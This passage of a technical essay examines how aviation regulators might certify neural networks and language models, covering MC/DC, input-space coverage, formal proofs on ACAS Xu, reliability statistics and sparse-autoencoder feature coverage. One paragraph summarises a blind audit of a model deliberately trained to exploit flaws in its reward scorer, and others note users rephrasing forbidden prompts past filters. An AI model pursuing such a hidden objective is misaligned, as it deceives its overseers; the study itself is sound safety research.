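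EASA and the FAA therefore disagree mostly about emphasis. EASA asks for many measurements of the trained model, and the FAA asks how the developer obtained the data. This difference could affect the outcome when the evidence conflicts, for example when a developer has followed every step but the model still behaves oddly in one part of its ODD. The FAA's position gives the clearer answer that the model should not fly until someone has dealt with the behaviour.

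### The limit at Level C

The early arrangements have one thing in common, which is that they stop short of Levels A and B:

| Level | Coverage of the code under DO-178C | EASA's initial position on machine learning | Draft ED-324/ARP6983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Statement, decision and MC/DC | Not accepted | Outside its scope |
| B | Statement and decision | Not accepted | Outside its scope |
| C | Statement | Accepted for supervised learning | Within its scope |
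| D | None | Accepted for supervised learning | Within its scope |

The first FAA case was also Level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for Levels A and B.

Regulators have therefore postponed deciding what should replace MC/DC. Developers who stay within these limits do not have to achieve MC/DC, even on the inference code. The new objectives for data and ODD coverage are useful additions at Levels C and D, but no one has had to argue that they would be sufficient at Level A.

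Researchers have not settled the matter either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, describes great potential for AI and machine learning in autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

The limit depends on the design assurance level, which is only loosely related to how difficult a network is to check. A network that compresses a collision-avoidance system's advice tables would probably be Level B and therefore excluded, even though a developer could check every entry. No such check is possible for the sign reader that can brake the aircraft, but it is acceptable because it is Level C. The rule makes sense as a way to limit the harm from mistakes while regulators gain experience, but it doesn't identify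 the networks with the best evidence.

On paper, the draft standard could apply to a network whose failure might destroy a typical small single-engine aeroplane, because the FAA's 2011 guidance accepted Level C for catastrophic failures on those aircraft, but it could not apply to a network that posed the same danger to an airliner. In practice, a regulator would probably look closely at the first application for a small aeroplane.

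Developers may also try to stay under the limit by dividing a function among several components. Dmitriev and colleagues did this with their two Level D networks and a monitor. Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA won't allow a lower level simply because a network is part of a larger system. It is less clear how EASA would treat two networks that check each other, since the case for a lower level would depend on their independence.

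### Cars, spacecraft and general testing standards

Other industries use structural coverage for critical software too. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, grades risks from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the most serious, the reverse of aviation's order. It highly recommends MC/DC at ASIL D and recommends it at the lower grades. In European spaceflight, the ECSS standards require full MC/DC for software in the most critical category.

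The automotive and space industries have both added separate guidance for machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Like EASA's guidance, it emphasizes data quality. It also calls for developers to assemble their evidence into an argument that the system is safe. ECSS published a handbook on machine learning the same year. The handbook contains only advice, so a space project can follow it without having to reach any particular coverage figure.

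Neuron coverage has had more success in general software testing standards. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI systems, lists neuron coverage and several related measures that researchers have proposed, including sign-sign coverage. But technical reports are only informational, so no one has to meet a target for any of these measures. Most of the evidence that neuron coverage is a poor guide to faults also appeared in or after 2020.

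A newer document, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, explains how to apply the general testing standards to AI. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has a short clause called "Specialist test coverage measures", separate from the one on common measures. Neuron coverage could fall under that heading, but the heading doesn't establish that the document recommends it. The draft takes a risk-based approach, in which testers first identify what could go wrong with a system and then choose suitable techniques. They could use a coverage measure if it addressed a particular risk, but would have to explain the choice.

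## How far the input space can be covered

EASA expects tests to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) but leaves developers to work out how. They can use several methods without knowing what any particular neuron does. They can divide the operating conditions into ranges and test the combinations. They can also try to prove that the network behaves correctly for every input, or test it on a large random sample and calculate how often it is likely to fail.

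### Dividing the conditions into ranges

Suppose the ODD of the runway sign reader has ten parameters, such as distance, angle and brightness, and the developer divides each one into five ranges. This gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations of ranges. Photographing one combination a minute, day and night, would take more than 18 years.

Pairwise coverage is easier to achieve. It requires every combination of ranges for any two parameters to appear in at least one test. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 1,125. Each picture covers 45 of these, one for each pair, because it has a value for every parameter, such as distance, angle and brightness. The developer therefore needs at least 25 pictures, and in practice somewhat more, because some pictures repeat combinations that others already cover.

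Cheng and colleagues, who called MC/DC trivial for some networks and intractable for others, proposed a more general measure in the same 2018 paper. Their k-projection coverage looks at every group of k parameters. With n parameters of m ranges each, the number of combinations to cover is:

(number of ways to choose k of the n parameters) × mᵏ

| Parameters considered together | 10 parameters, 5 ranges each | 20 parameters, 3 ranges each |
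|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 (pairwise) | 1,125 | 1,710 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 30,780 |
| All | 9,765,625 | 3,486,784,401 |

The last column is based on an example from the paper, a set of traffic scenarios. (The paper prints 10,260 for groups of three, but its formula gives 30,780.)

Developers can also give some ranges more weight. If fog has a weight of 3 and dusk 2, the test set needs six pictures of fog at dusk. Rules can exclude combinations that never occur, such as heavy rain from a clear sky. Finding the smallest set of tests is easy when k is 1, but Cheng and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete when k is 3, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their prototype used integer programming to choose scenarios for a network that detects the car in front, then generated realistic pictures of them.

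It makes sense to look at inputs instead of neurons because a neuron usually lacks the clear meaning of a condition in a handwritten program. An engineer writes each condition to divide up the inputs, for example into speeds at which the aircraft is taxiing and speeds at which it isn't, and MC/DC tests those divisions. For a neural network, experts can make the divisions themselves by writing an operational design domain (ODD). However, these divisions are the experts' guess at which differences matter to the network, unlike a program's conditions, which are the divisions the program actually uses.

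### Covering every combination for VerticalCAS

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) aimed for at least one test in every full combination, a more demanding target than covering pairs. The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, tried this on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend.

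| Parameter | Values | Ranges at first | Ranges used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time until closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possibilities | 9 | 1 |
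| **Combinations** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

Their method starts by merging similar parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain, though VerticalCAS had too few parameters to need this. The developer then looks for dependencies between parameters. Some follow exactly from physics, and others are statistical patterns the developer has to estimate from data. The developer uses these dependencies to help identify and remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter, then divides the rest into cells and checks which cells the tests have reached.

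For VerticalCAS, physics was enough. An aircraft that can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute cannot reach another one far above it in a few seconds. The researchers counted a vertical gap of 100 feet or less as a conflict, so with t seconds left, only relative altitudes up to this limit matter:

limit in feet = the smaller of 1,500 and 100 + (3,200 / 60) × t

With six seconds left, the limit is 420 feet. With more than about 26 seconds left, the whole range matters. A second rule removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Together, the two rules reduced the 192,000 combinations by 60%, to 76,416.

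The researchers then checked 1.97 million records from simulations they had run for earlier studies. These records reached 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and only 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant cells (2.62%). The researchers had not designed these simulations for coverage, so the low figures are not evidence of a flaw in VerticalCAS. They do show that a large test set can cover little of the input space. Each covered cell held about 300 records on average, and the rules excluded more than two-thirds of the covered cells.

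The analysis also lists the missing combinations, which an engineer can turn into new simulated encounters.

Most of the reduction came before the two rules were applied, when the researchers gave two parameters a single range each. They assumed that the other aircraft flies level. If it can also climb or descend, its vertical speed must be divided into 32 ranges again, and the altitude limit must rise faster with time. They left out the previous advice because it serves to keep the advice steady, not to describe the encounter. But a fault may appear only after one particular piece of advice, as researchers found in a related system, ACAS Xu.

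Stefani and colleagues call their reduction conservative, meaning that it discards no combination relevant to safety. This is convincing for the altitude limit, which depends only on what the aircraft can physically do, but less so for the rule about aircraft moving apart. Suppose an aircraft is 200 feet below another and descending slowly, with 40 seconds left. The situation is harmless unless the network wrongly tells the pilot to climb, and tests that left out such encounters would not reveal that error.

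### Faults inside a covered cell

One record is enough to cover a cell, even if the network is wrong elsewhere in the same cell. Stefani and colleagues therefore describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

Suppose a tester of the two-sensor network from earlier divides each reading, from 0 to 1, into five equal ranges and tests the middle of each of the 25 cells. The two readings then differ by 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. These tests expose the fault in which h₂ has the wrong sign. If the required threshold is 0.3, they also show that the network's threshold of 0.5 is wrong, because the network doesn't flag a difference of 0.4. Tests with full neuron coverage could miss both faults. But if the required threshold is 0.45, all 25 tests pass even though the network is wrong for a difference of 0.47. Smaller cells would expose smaller errors but require more tests.

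This network at least receives nothing but the two readings, whereas the sign reader receives 49,152 numbers. Dividing each of those into just two ranges would give about 10¹⁴⁷⁹⁶ combinations, so the developer has to describe pictures by properties such as distance and angle. Each cell then contains a vast number of different pictures, and the network may react to differences that those properties don't capture. The steering network, for example, turned into the guardrail when a picture was slightly darker, and both versions of the picture could easily belong to the same cell.

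Coverage also depends on who defines the operational design domain (ODD). In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for defining an ODD because they found that EASA's guidance didn't explain how. They applied it to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression, and got a more detailed ODD than others had written for the same use. The same tests could therefore fully cover one team's ODD but not another's.

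In a two-year project for EASA, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues (2024, *MLEAP*) looked for better ways to measure whether data are complete and representative. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect this, and tried various methods on tables of collision-avoidance data, on images and on speech. No method could separate out even some of the factors, and all needed expert interpretation. The speech experiments gave no helpful results. They recommend using the ODD to plan the data, then studying the trained model to find what the plan missed.

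### Proof in place of structural coverage

Aviation already has rules for replacing tests with proofs. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows formal analysis, which is mathematical reasoning about a precisely defined model of the software. The method must be sound, meaning it never declares a property true when it might be false.

MC/DC cannot measure whether a proof is thorough enough, as Brown, Delseny and colleagues explained in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010) while the committee was still drafting the supplement. Structural coverage records what happened when tests ran the code, but a proof considers all possible runs without performing any of them. The committee therefore went back to the purposes of structural coverage and looked for other ways to achieve them. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe the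 four activities that DO-333 substitutes:

| Activity | What the developer must show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | The proof covers each requirement completely, and its assumptions are justified | The proof is only as good as assumptions such as the range of a sensor |
| Complete | The requirements give an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output | Formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement |
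| Dataflow | The outputs depend only on the inputs they are supposed to depend on | A permitted dependency can still be wrong |
| Extraneous | No code lacks a requirement | People have to check for unreachable code by review |

In the draft that Brown and colleagues describe, a developer who can't show that the requirements are complete must return to structural coverage. If the proof is about the source code, the developer must also show that the compiler preserved the property. The draft still requires some testing of the finished program.

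According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), proofs affect the objectives for checking a program's verification, which include structural coverage, but not the objectives for verifying the program itself.

Airbus has used this approach on parts of the critical software for the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes each low-level requirement as a formal contract and programs a function to fulfil it. A tool then tries to prove that the function fulfils the contract for every permitted input. Moy and colleagues report that this took less effort overall than testing each function, especially when the software changed later. But the trade publication Military Embedded Systems calls the lack of general agreement on how to apply DO-333 a major obstacle to wider use.

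A neural network could pass the first activity if someone managed to prove that it meets its requirements. The other three activities don't suit neural networks well. Nobody can specify the right output for every possible picture. In a fully connected network, nearly every output depends on every input, so searching for unintended dependencies reveals little. Reviewers can't identify weights that serve no requirement.

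### What a proof about a network looks like

The two-sensor network is small enough for a proof by hand. The claim is that it raises the flag exactly when the readings differ by more than 0.5. The sums in h₁ and h₂ always add up to −0.2, so they cannot both be positive, which leaves three cases:

- If only h₁ is active, y = x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. This is positive exactly when the first reading is higher by more than 0.5.
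- If only h₂ is active, y = x₂ − x₁ − 0.5, and the same argument applies with the sensors swapped.
- If neither is active, the readings differ by at most 0.1 and y is −0.4.

These three calculations prove the result for infinitely many inputs. With a required threshold of 0.45, the proof would fail in the first case and reveal an input such as (0.47, 0), which the 25 tests missed.

Larger networks have far more cases. With 300 ReLU neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

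### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turning left or right. Its developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than three megabytes in total. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

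Every network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The option with the lowest score is chosen.

Earlier checks of ACAS Xu used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out errors between the tested points. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program of the same name that searches a region of inputs for one that violates a property. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the program shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region.

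The program avoids most of the 2³⁰⁰ cases. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, and repairs these mismatches as it goes. It considers "active" and "inactive" as separate cases only after repairing the same neuron five times. It also keeps narrowing the range each neuron's values can take. If a neuron's sum can't be positive anywhere in the region, the neuron must be inactive, so the program can skip the active case. Separating the cases for about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

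The researchers checked ten properties, which the table simplifies:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time for completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear" (two properties) | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
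| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the new advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Three other properties about consistent advice | 1 each | All proved | 83 hours |

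The 35 counterexamples in the second row were acceptable because the property was too strict. The networks tended to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft was far away. The counterexample for "weak left" was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had shown the same problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network. In both cases, engineers could trace the failed proof to a cause, much as they do with an unexecuted branch.

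These results would not fully satisfy DO-333. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so it could not guarantee that rounding errors never affected an answer and wasn't strictly sound. The aircraft's computer also rounds, perhaps differently, as the helicopter weight estimator showed.

A proof also covers only the stated property. Proving that a network advises "strong right" when an aircraft approaches from the left does not guarantee good advice when one approaches from the right. The ten properties are far from a full specification of ACAS Xu.

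Coverage and formal verification can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues suggest using coverage to make sure that the important scenarios are included, and formal verification to check robustness within each one. For VerticalCAS, this would mean proving a property throughout each of the 76,416 cells instead of testing one point in each. If each cell took a minute, the proofs would take 53 days on one processor, or less if split among several. Cells on the boundary between two kinds of advice would need to be divided further. For a small network with few inputs, such proofs would be much stronger evidence than MC/DC provides for ordinary code.

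### Larger networks and images

Even on the small ACAS Xu networks, the time needed for a proof rose steeply with the size of the input region. One experiment tested local robustness, meaning how far the inputs could move from a chosen point without changing the advice. For one point, the proof took six seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when the limit was 0.1. Proving robustness around all points at once was possible only for smaller networks.

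Most research has concentrated on local robustness, as Cheng and colleagues noted in 2018. Researchers have since proved local robustness for image networks with millions of weights, but each proof covers only one picture and small changes to its pixels. If a developer proved robustness for 10,000 pictures of runway signs, the proofs would not cover a sign seen from a new angle.

*Conv-Reluplex* (November 2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, the type usually used for images. It still cites Reluplex's success with ACAS Xu to argue that the method has potential on real-world networks. Stefani and colleagues wrote the same year that formal methods often struggle with the size of deep networks.

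The sign reader's main problem is that nobody can state its requirement mathematically, and faster programs would not solve that. A proof would need an exact definition of which sets of 49,152 numbers show a "do not enter" sign.

### How many hours without a failure

Random testing doesn't need a mathematical definition of a sign, because a person can look at each picture and judge the network's answer. However, the number of tests required makes random testing difficult.

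Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of p per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is:

(1 − p)ᵗ ≈ e⁻ᵖᵗ

To support a claim that the rate is below p with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system with rate p would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

e⁻ᵖᵗ ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

If the system fails once during the test, the total rises to about 4.7/p, provided the developer leaves the system unchanged. If the developer repairs or retrains it, the earlier hours were spent testing a different system.

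The table applies the rule to the FAA's probability limits for large aeroplanes. The figures are only a guide, because those limits cover more than software.

| Level | Failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running continuously | 100 systems at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 34 years |
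| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |

Testing alone is hopeless at Level A but realistic at Levels C and D, where regulators intend to accept machine learning first.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would have to wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single system, or 114 years with 10,000 of them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also argued that testing could not establish failure rates this low.

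Butler and Finelli looked at several ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how much a program improves during debugging. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

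Testing faster than real time can also reduce the time needed when a system receives inputs rarely but processes them quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing this way saves no time.

Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more optimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014). Ashmore argues that developers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and developers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

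### Systems that check each other

Redundancy also seems to reduce the testing needed. Suppose three programs vote on each answer, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are unrelated, two or more will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. Testers could confirm each program's failure rate in a few years and use it to calculate the rate for all three together.

The calculation depends on the failures being independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Such experiments can show that programs are not independent, but they can't confirm independence at very low failure rates. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, testers would need more than 1,000 years to have a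 reasonable chance of seeing one.

The runway-sign system with two networks and a monitor relies on the same assumption. Its developers made the networks as different as they could, but that does not guarantee independent failures. Knight and Leveson's programs were written by different people and still failed together more often than independence would predict. For a Level C function, the developers could avoid the assumption by testing both networks and the monitor as one system for 300,000 hours of realistic operation.

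### Sampling the right conditions

The 3/p rule assumes that the test conditions are typical of operation. Suppose it snows during one operating hour in 1,000, and the sign reader fails whenever it snows. A test in a climate without snow would record no failures however long it lasted, while the true failure rate would be about one in 1,000 hours.

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has made this assumption central to its audits of AI systems. The audit scheme is for AI in general, not specifically for aircraft, and was designed with the European Union's AI Act in mind. Under the scheme, described in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a developer has to define the conditions of use statistically and set minimum performance requirements according to the risk. The system must then pass a statistical test on independent random samples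 from those conditions.

In one example, a system must be right more than 90% of the time, and it is right in 94% of the tests. With 100 tests, this isn't enough to show that it meets the requirement, because a system that was right exactly 90% of the time would have an 11.7% chance of doing at least as well. With 200 tests, that chance falls to 3.2%, below the usual limit of 5%, so the system passes.

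Testing several requirements increases the chance that a system passes one by luck. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a system that just misses every requirement has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of the ten is run at 0.5%.

The conditions are usually defined in writing, and people can interpret the definition differently. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow an idea from consumer law and ask how an average informed user would understand the text. This seems workable for a network that reads signs, but much less so for a language model, whose users can type anything.

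The samples must also be independent of the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a network for detecting pneumonia whose developers randomly divided 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients into training and validation sets. Many patients had X-rays in both sets, so the network could recognise the patient instead of the disease. When the developers kept each patient's X-rays in a single set, the network's performance fell. Runway pictures from the same video could cause the same problem if they were split between the sets.

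A random sample and a set of tests that covers every cell serve different purposes. The random sample contains few rare conditions, while the covering set contains far too many of them to estimate the failure rate in service. A developer can combine the two by testing each cell separately and weighting the results:

overall failure rate = sum over all cells of (share of operation in the cell) × (failure rate in the cell)

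If the sign reader misreads 10% of signs in fog, and 1% of the signs it encounters are in fog, fog adds 0.1 percentage points to its overall error rate. The developer needs operational records to estimate the share of signs that appear in each condition, and the estimates are least reliable for the rarest conditions. The shares also change when an airline starts flying to foggier airports, so Schweighofer and colleagues call for continuous monitoring after a system enters service.

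## Whether a general-purpose model could be certified by coverage

Aviation companies are interested in large language models as well as single-purpose networks. Airbus signed an agreement with the French firm Mistral AI in May 2026, and the first uses are likely to be documentation and pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. EASA's 2024 concept paper left generative AI for later. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the proposed third issue covers language models, but only in systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. EASA considers that no one can currently certify artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do any task. A general-purpose model falls between these two categories, because it keeps all its other abilities even when a company gives it one job.

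A coverage-based certificate for such a model would mean that the tests exercised everything in the model that matters, that the model passed, and that someone accounted for whatever the tests missed. This would be a good reason to trust the model only if five things were true:

1. The requirements are complete enough for testers to derive tests from them.
2. The operating conditions have known limits.
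3. The model has internal units whose function people know.
4. The developer can remove or justify whatever the tests leave uncovered.
5. The approved model stays fixed, and behaves in tests as it does in use.

Conventional avionics software meets all five conditions reasonably well. A language model that fails one of them isn't necessarily dangerous, but a coverage figure is much weaker evidence of whether it is safe.

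### Requirements for a model with no fixed job

Like requirements for aircraft software, requirements for a general-purpose model would not describe every output. AI companies already publish rules for how their models should behave. A tester can turn a rule such as "do not explain how to make nerve gas" into hundreds of prompts and read the answers. Someone could write a fairly complete set of requirements for a model used only to translate an airline's cabin announcements.

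Deciding what counts as a pass is harder for a general-purpose model. A requirement to brake within three seconds has one right result, but a question about a contract can have many good answers and many subtly bad ones. Human graders can deal with some of this, as they do in examinations, so the difficulty probably does not rule out certification.

Writing complete requirements is the bigger problem. The extra switch between operating modes on HETE-2 could be identified as unintended because the specification listed the permitted switches. If a language model's requirement is to answer users' questions helpfully, a sonnet, a tax calculation and a chess move all satisfy it, and almost nothing can be identified as unintended. Limiting the requirements to cabin announcements would make nearly everything the model can do unintended, and the developer would have to account for all of it.

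EASA has acknowledged a milder form of this problem for all systems that learn from data. It warns that their behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by the usual method of breaking requirements down into more detailed ones.

Listing what a general-purpose model must not do is easier than fully describing what it should do, but a tester can't check a prohibition against every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the rest include far more ways of asking about nerve gas than anyone could try.

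### Where the operating conditions end

A developer could describe the conditions for a language model with parameters such as language, subject, task and length of text. Ten parameters with ten values each would give 4,500 pairs of values to cover. Testing them would take little effort, since a computer can run thousands of prompts and nobody has to collect photographs in particular weather conditions. The developer would probably find some neglected combinations, such as legal questions in Finnish.

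These parameters are less informative than physical ones. A network that can read a sign at 40 metres and at 50 metres can probably read it at 45, but there is no similar way to interpolate between French and Finnish, or between tax law and chess. Small differences within a cell can also matter. Ren and colleagues found that a single misspelling can change a model's answer, and a list of operating conditions is unlikely to include a parameter for misspellings.

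The developer also has to keep the model within its specified operating conditions. The helicopter weight estimator's monitor does this by comparing measurements with fixed limits, but deciding whether a question is about medicine usually takes another learned model, which makes mistakes of its own. Some users will also deliberately rephrase a forbidden question until it gets through, a problem that natural conditions such as fog don't pose for a sign reader.

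Inputs are even harder to bound for models that act as agents. An agent may search the web or run a program and read the result, so its actions determine part of its next input. The developer would have to set limits on the web pages the agent might find as well as on what the user might type.

### Features in place of neurons

One problem with neuron coverage is that a neuron in a large network seldom has one clear role. A popular explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many of them. Researchers try to separate these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the first network's activations while leaving the first network unchanged.

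*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form. Let h be the list of D numbers that one layer produces for a token. The encoder turns it into a much longer list z of K numbers, called features, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original:

z = f(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

The W's are tables of weights, the b's are biases, and f and g are activation functions. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most of the features at zero. A common way to do both is to minimise:

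‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_K|)

The constant λ sets how strongly training discourages active features. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most, or by changing its value and seeing how the model's output changes.

Features have advantages over neurons as units of coverage. If a feature responds to texts about ice on engine inlets and no test activates it, the tester knows what test to write. Testers can also change a feature's value to see whether it affects the answer, which is the part of MC/DC that neuron coverage lacks.

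*Less is Enough* (2026) comes close to proposing such a measure. It selects a set F of features that are relevant to a task and measures how many of them a collection of texts activates:

coverage(T) = |{i in F : feature i is active for some text in T}| / |F|

The method then generates new texts for the missing features. This resembles how a team working to DO-178C closes a coverage gap, but the aim is to produce more varied training data, and the paper doesn't propose the measure for certification.

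The best evidence that features can reveal unintended behaviour comes from a blind exercise. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. Unlike the researchers who tested coverage with a white square, these teams didn't know what they were looking for, though they knew there was something to find. They also had no coverage figure to help them decide when they could stop.

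### Which features should count?

A coverage percentage needs a fixed list of things to cover. A sparse autoencoder doesn't provide one, because the developer chooses the number of features, K, and changing K changes what the features are.

Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers and a test produces h = (3, 4). A dictionary with two features, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), describes this as 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second. Both are active, so the test achieves 100% coverage. Now add a third feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Five times this direction is (3, 4), so the new feature alone can describe the activation. Training would favour that description because the feature values add up to 5 instead of 7. The same test on the same model now covers one feature out of three.

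Real dictionaries behave similarly. As they grow, a broad feature may split into several narrow ones, or a feature may combine ideas that a smaller dictionary keeps apart. *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for Einstein that could be broken down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Either description is reasonable, but a test about Marie Curie might cover some of the three narrower features without covering the Einstein feature.

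A developer could raise coverage by choosing an autoencoder with a smaller dictionary of features, much as a programmer can make MC/DC easier to satisfy by splitting a decision. *Less is Enough* proves that its coverage indicator is exact, but only because the paper defines coverage by the features of the chosen autoencoder. The proof can't show that another autoencoder would give the same result.

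A regulator could solve part of this problem by prescribing a single dictionary. The coverage percentages would then be reproducible, unlike those from some neuron criteria, but they would still depend on two doubtful assumptions.

Certifying a model by feature coverage assumes, among other things, that a feature does what its label suggests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated new texts similar to those that activated a feature and found that many features with a clear apparent meaning often failed to respond to them. On average, the problem was worse in larger dictionaries. A tester could therefore write an excellent test about engine ice and leave the engine-ice feature uncovered. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that seemed to represent reasoning and found that inserting a few typical words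 into text that contained no reasoning activated many of them. A test could cover such a feature without making the model reason.

The other assumption is that the features account for everything important in the activations. Researchers can check this by replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this and several other tests, but notes that no list of the true features exists for comparison. The reconstruction normally leaves something out, which Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) call the "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders. Feature coverage could reach 100% without measuring anything in that remainder.

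Even very large dictionaries have such gaps. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained one with 34 million features on a single layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the features never became active on a large sample of text. A coverage report would count these as some 22 million gaps, most of which probably reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

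Feature coverage doesn't support a claim that testing is complete, but it could still help testers plan. A list of readable topics that no test has covered is more useful than a list of inactive neurons.

### Deactivating what nobody needs

For bought-in models, objective RU-03 of EASA's 2024 concept paper requires the applicant to analyse any model functions that the system won't use and prepare to deactivate them. RU-01 requires an assessment of the effects of reusing a model, and RU-02 requires an analysis of whether the model suits the new system's requirements. EASA also applies RU-02 and RU-03 to a model that a developer trains further, so further training an existing language model on aircraft manuals wouldn't avoid them.

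RU-03 makes sense for a detector that recognises 80 kinds of object in pictures. If the aircraft needs only three, a programmer can discard the other 77 outputs. A language model has no separate output for chemistry or poetry, because every function produces tokens from the same vocabulary. It would also need some chemistry if it had to discuss de-icing fluid.

Developers have tried several ways of removing abilities from the model itself:

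| Method | What the developer does | Evidence on whether the ability is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Trains the finished model to lose certain knowledge | Further training on some of the removed facts can bring back others |
| Suppressing features | Changes the values of related autoencoder features | It can work on narrow topics, but affects other abilities |
| Pruning | Deletes weights that seem unnecessary | It can remove safe behaviour without much effect on ordinary performance |
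| Filtering the training data | Leaves the subject out before training | This resists later retraining better, but the model can still use information in the prompt |

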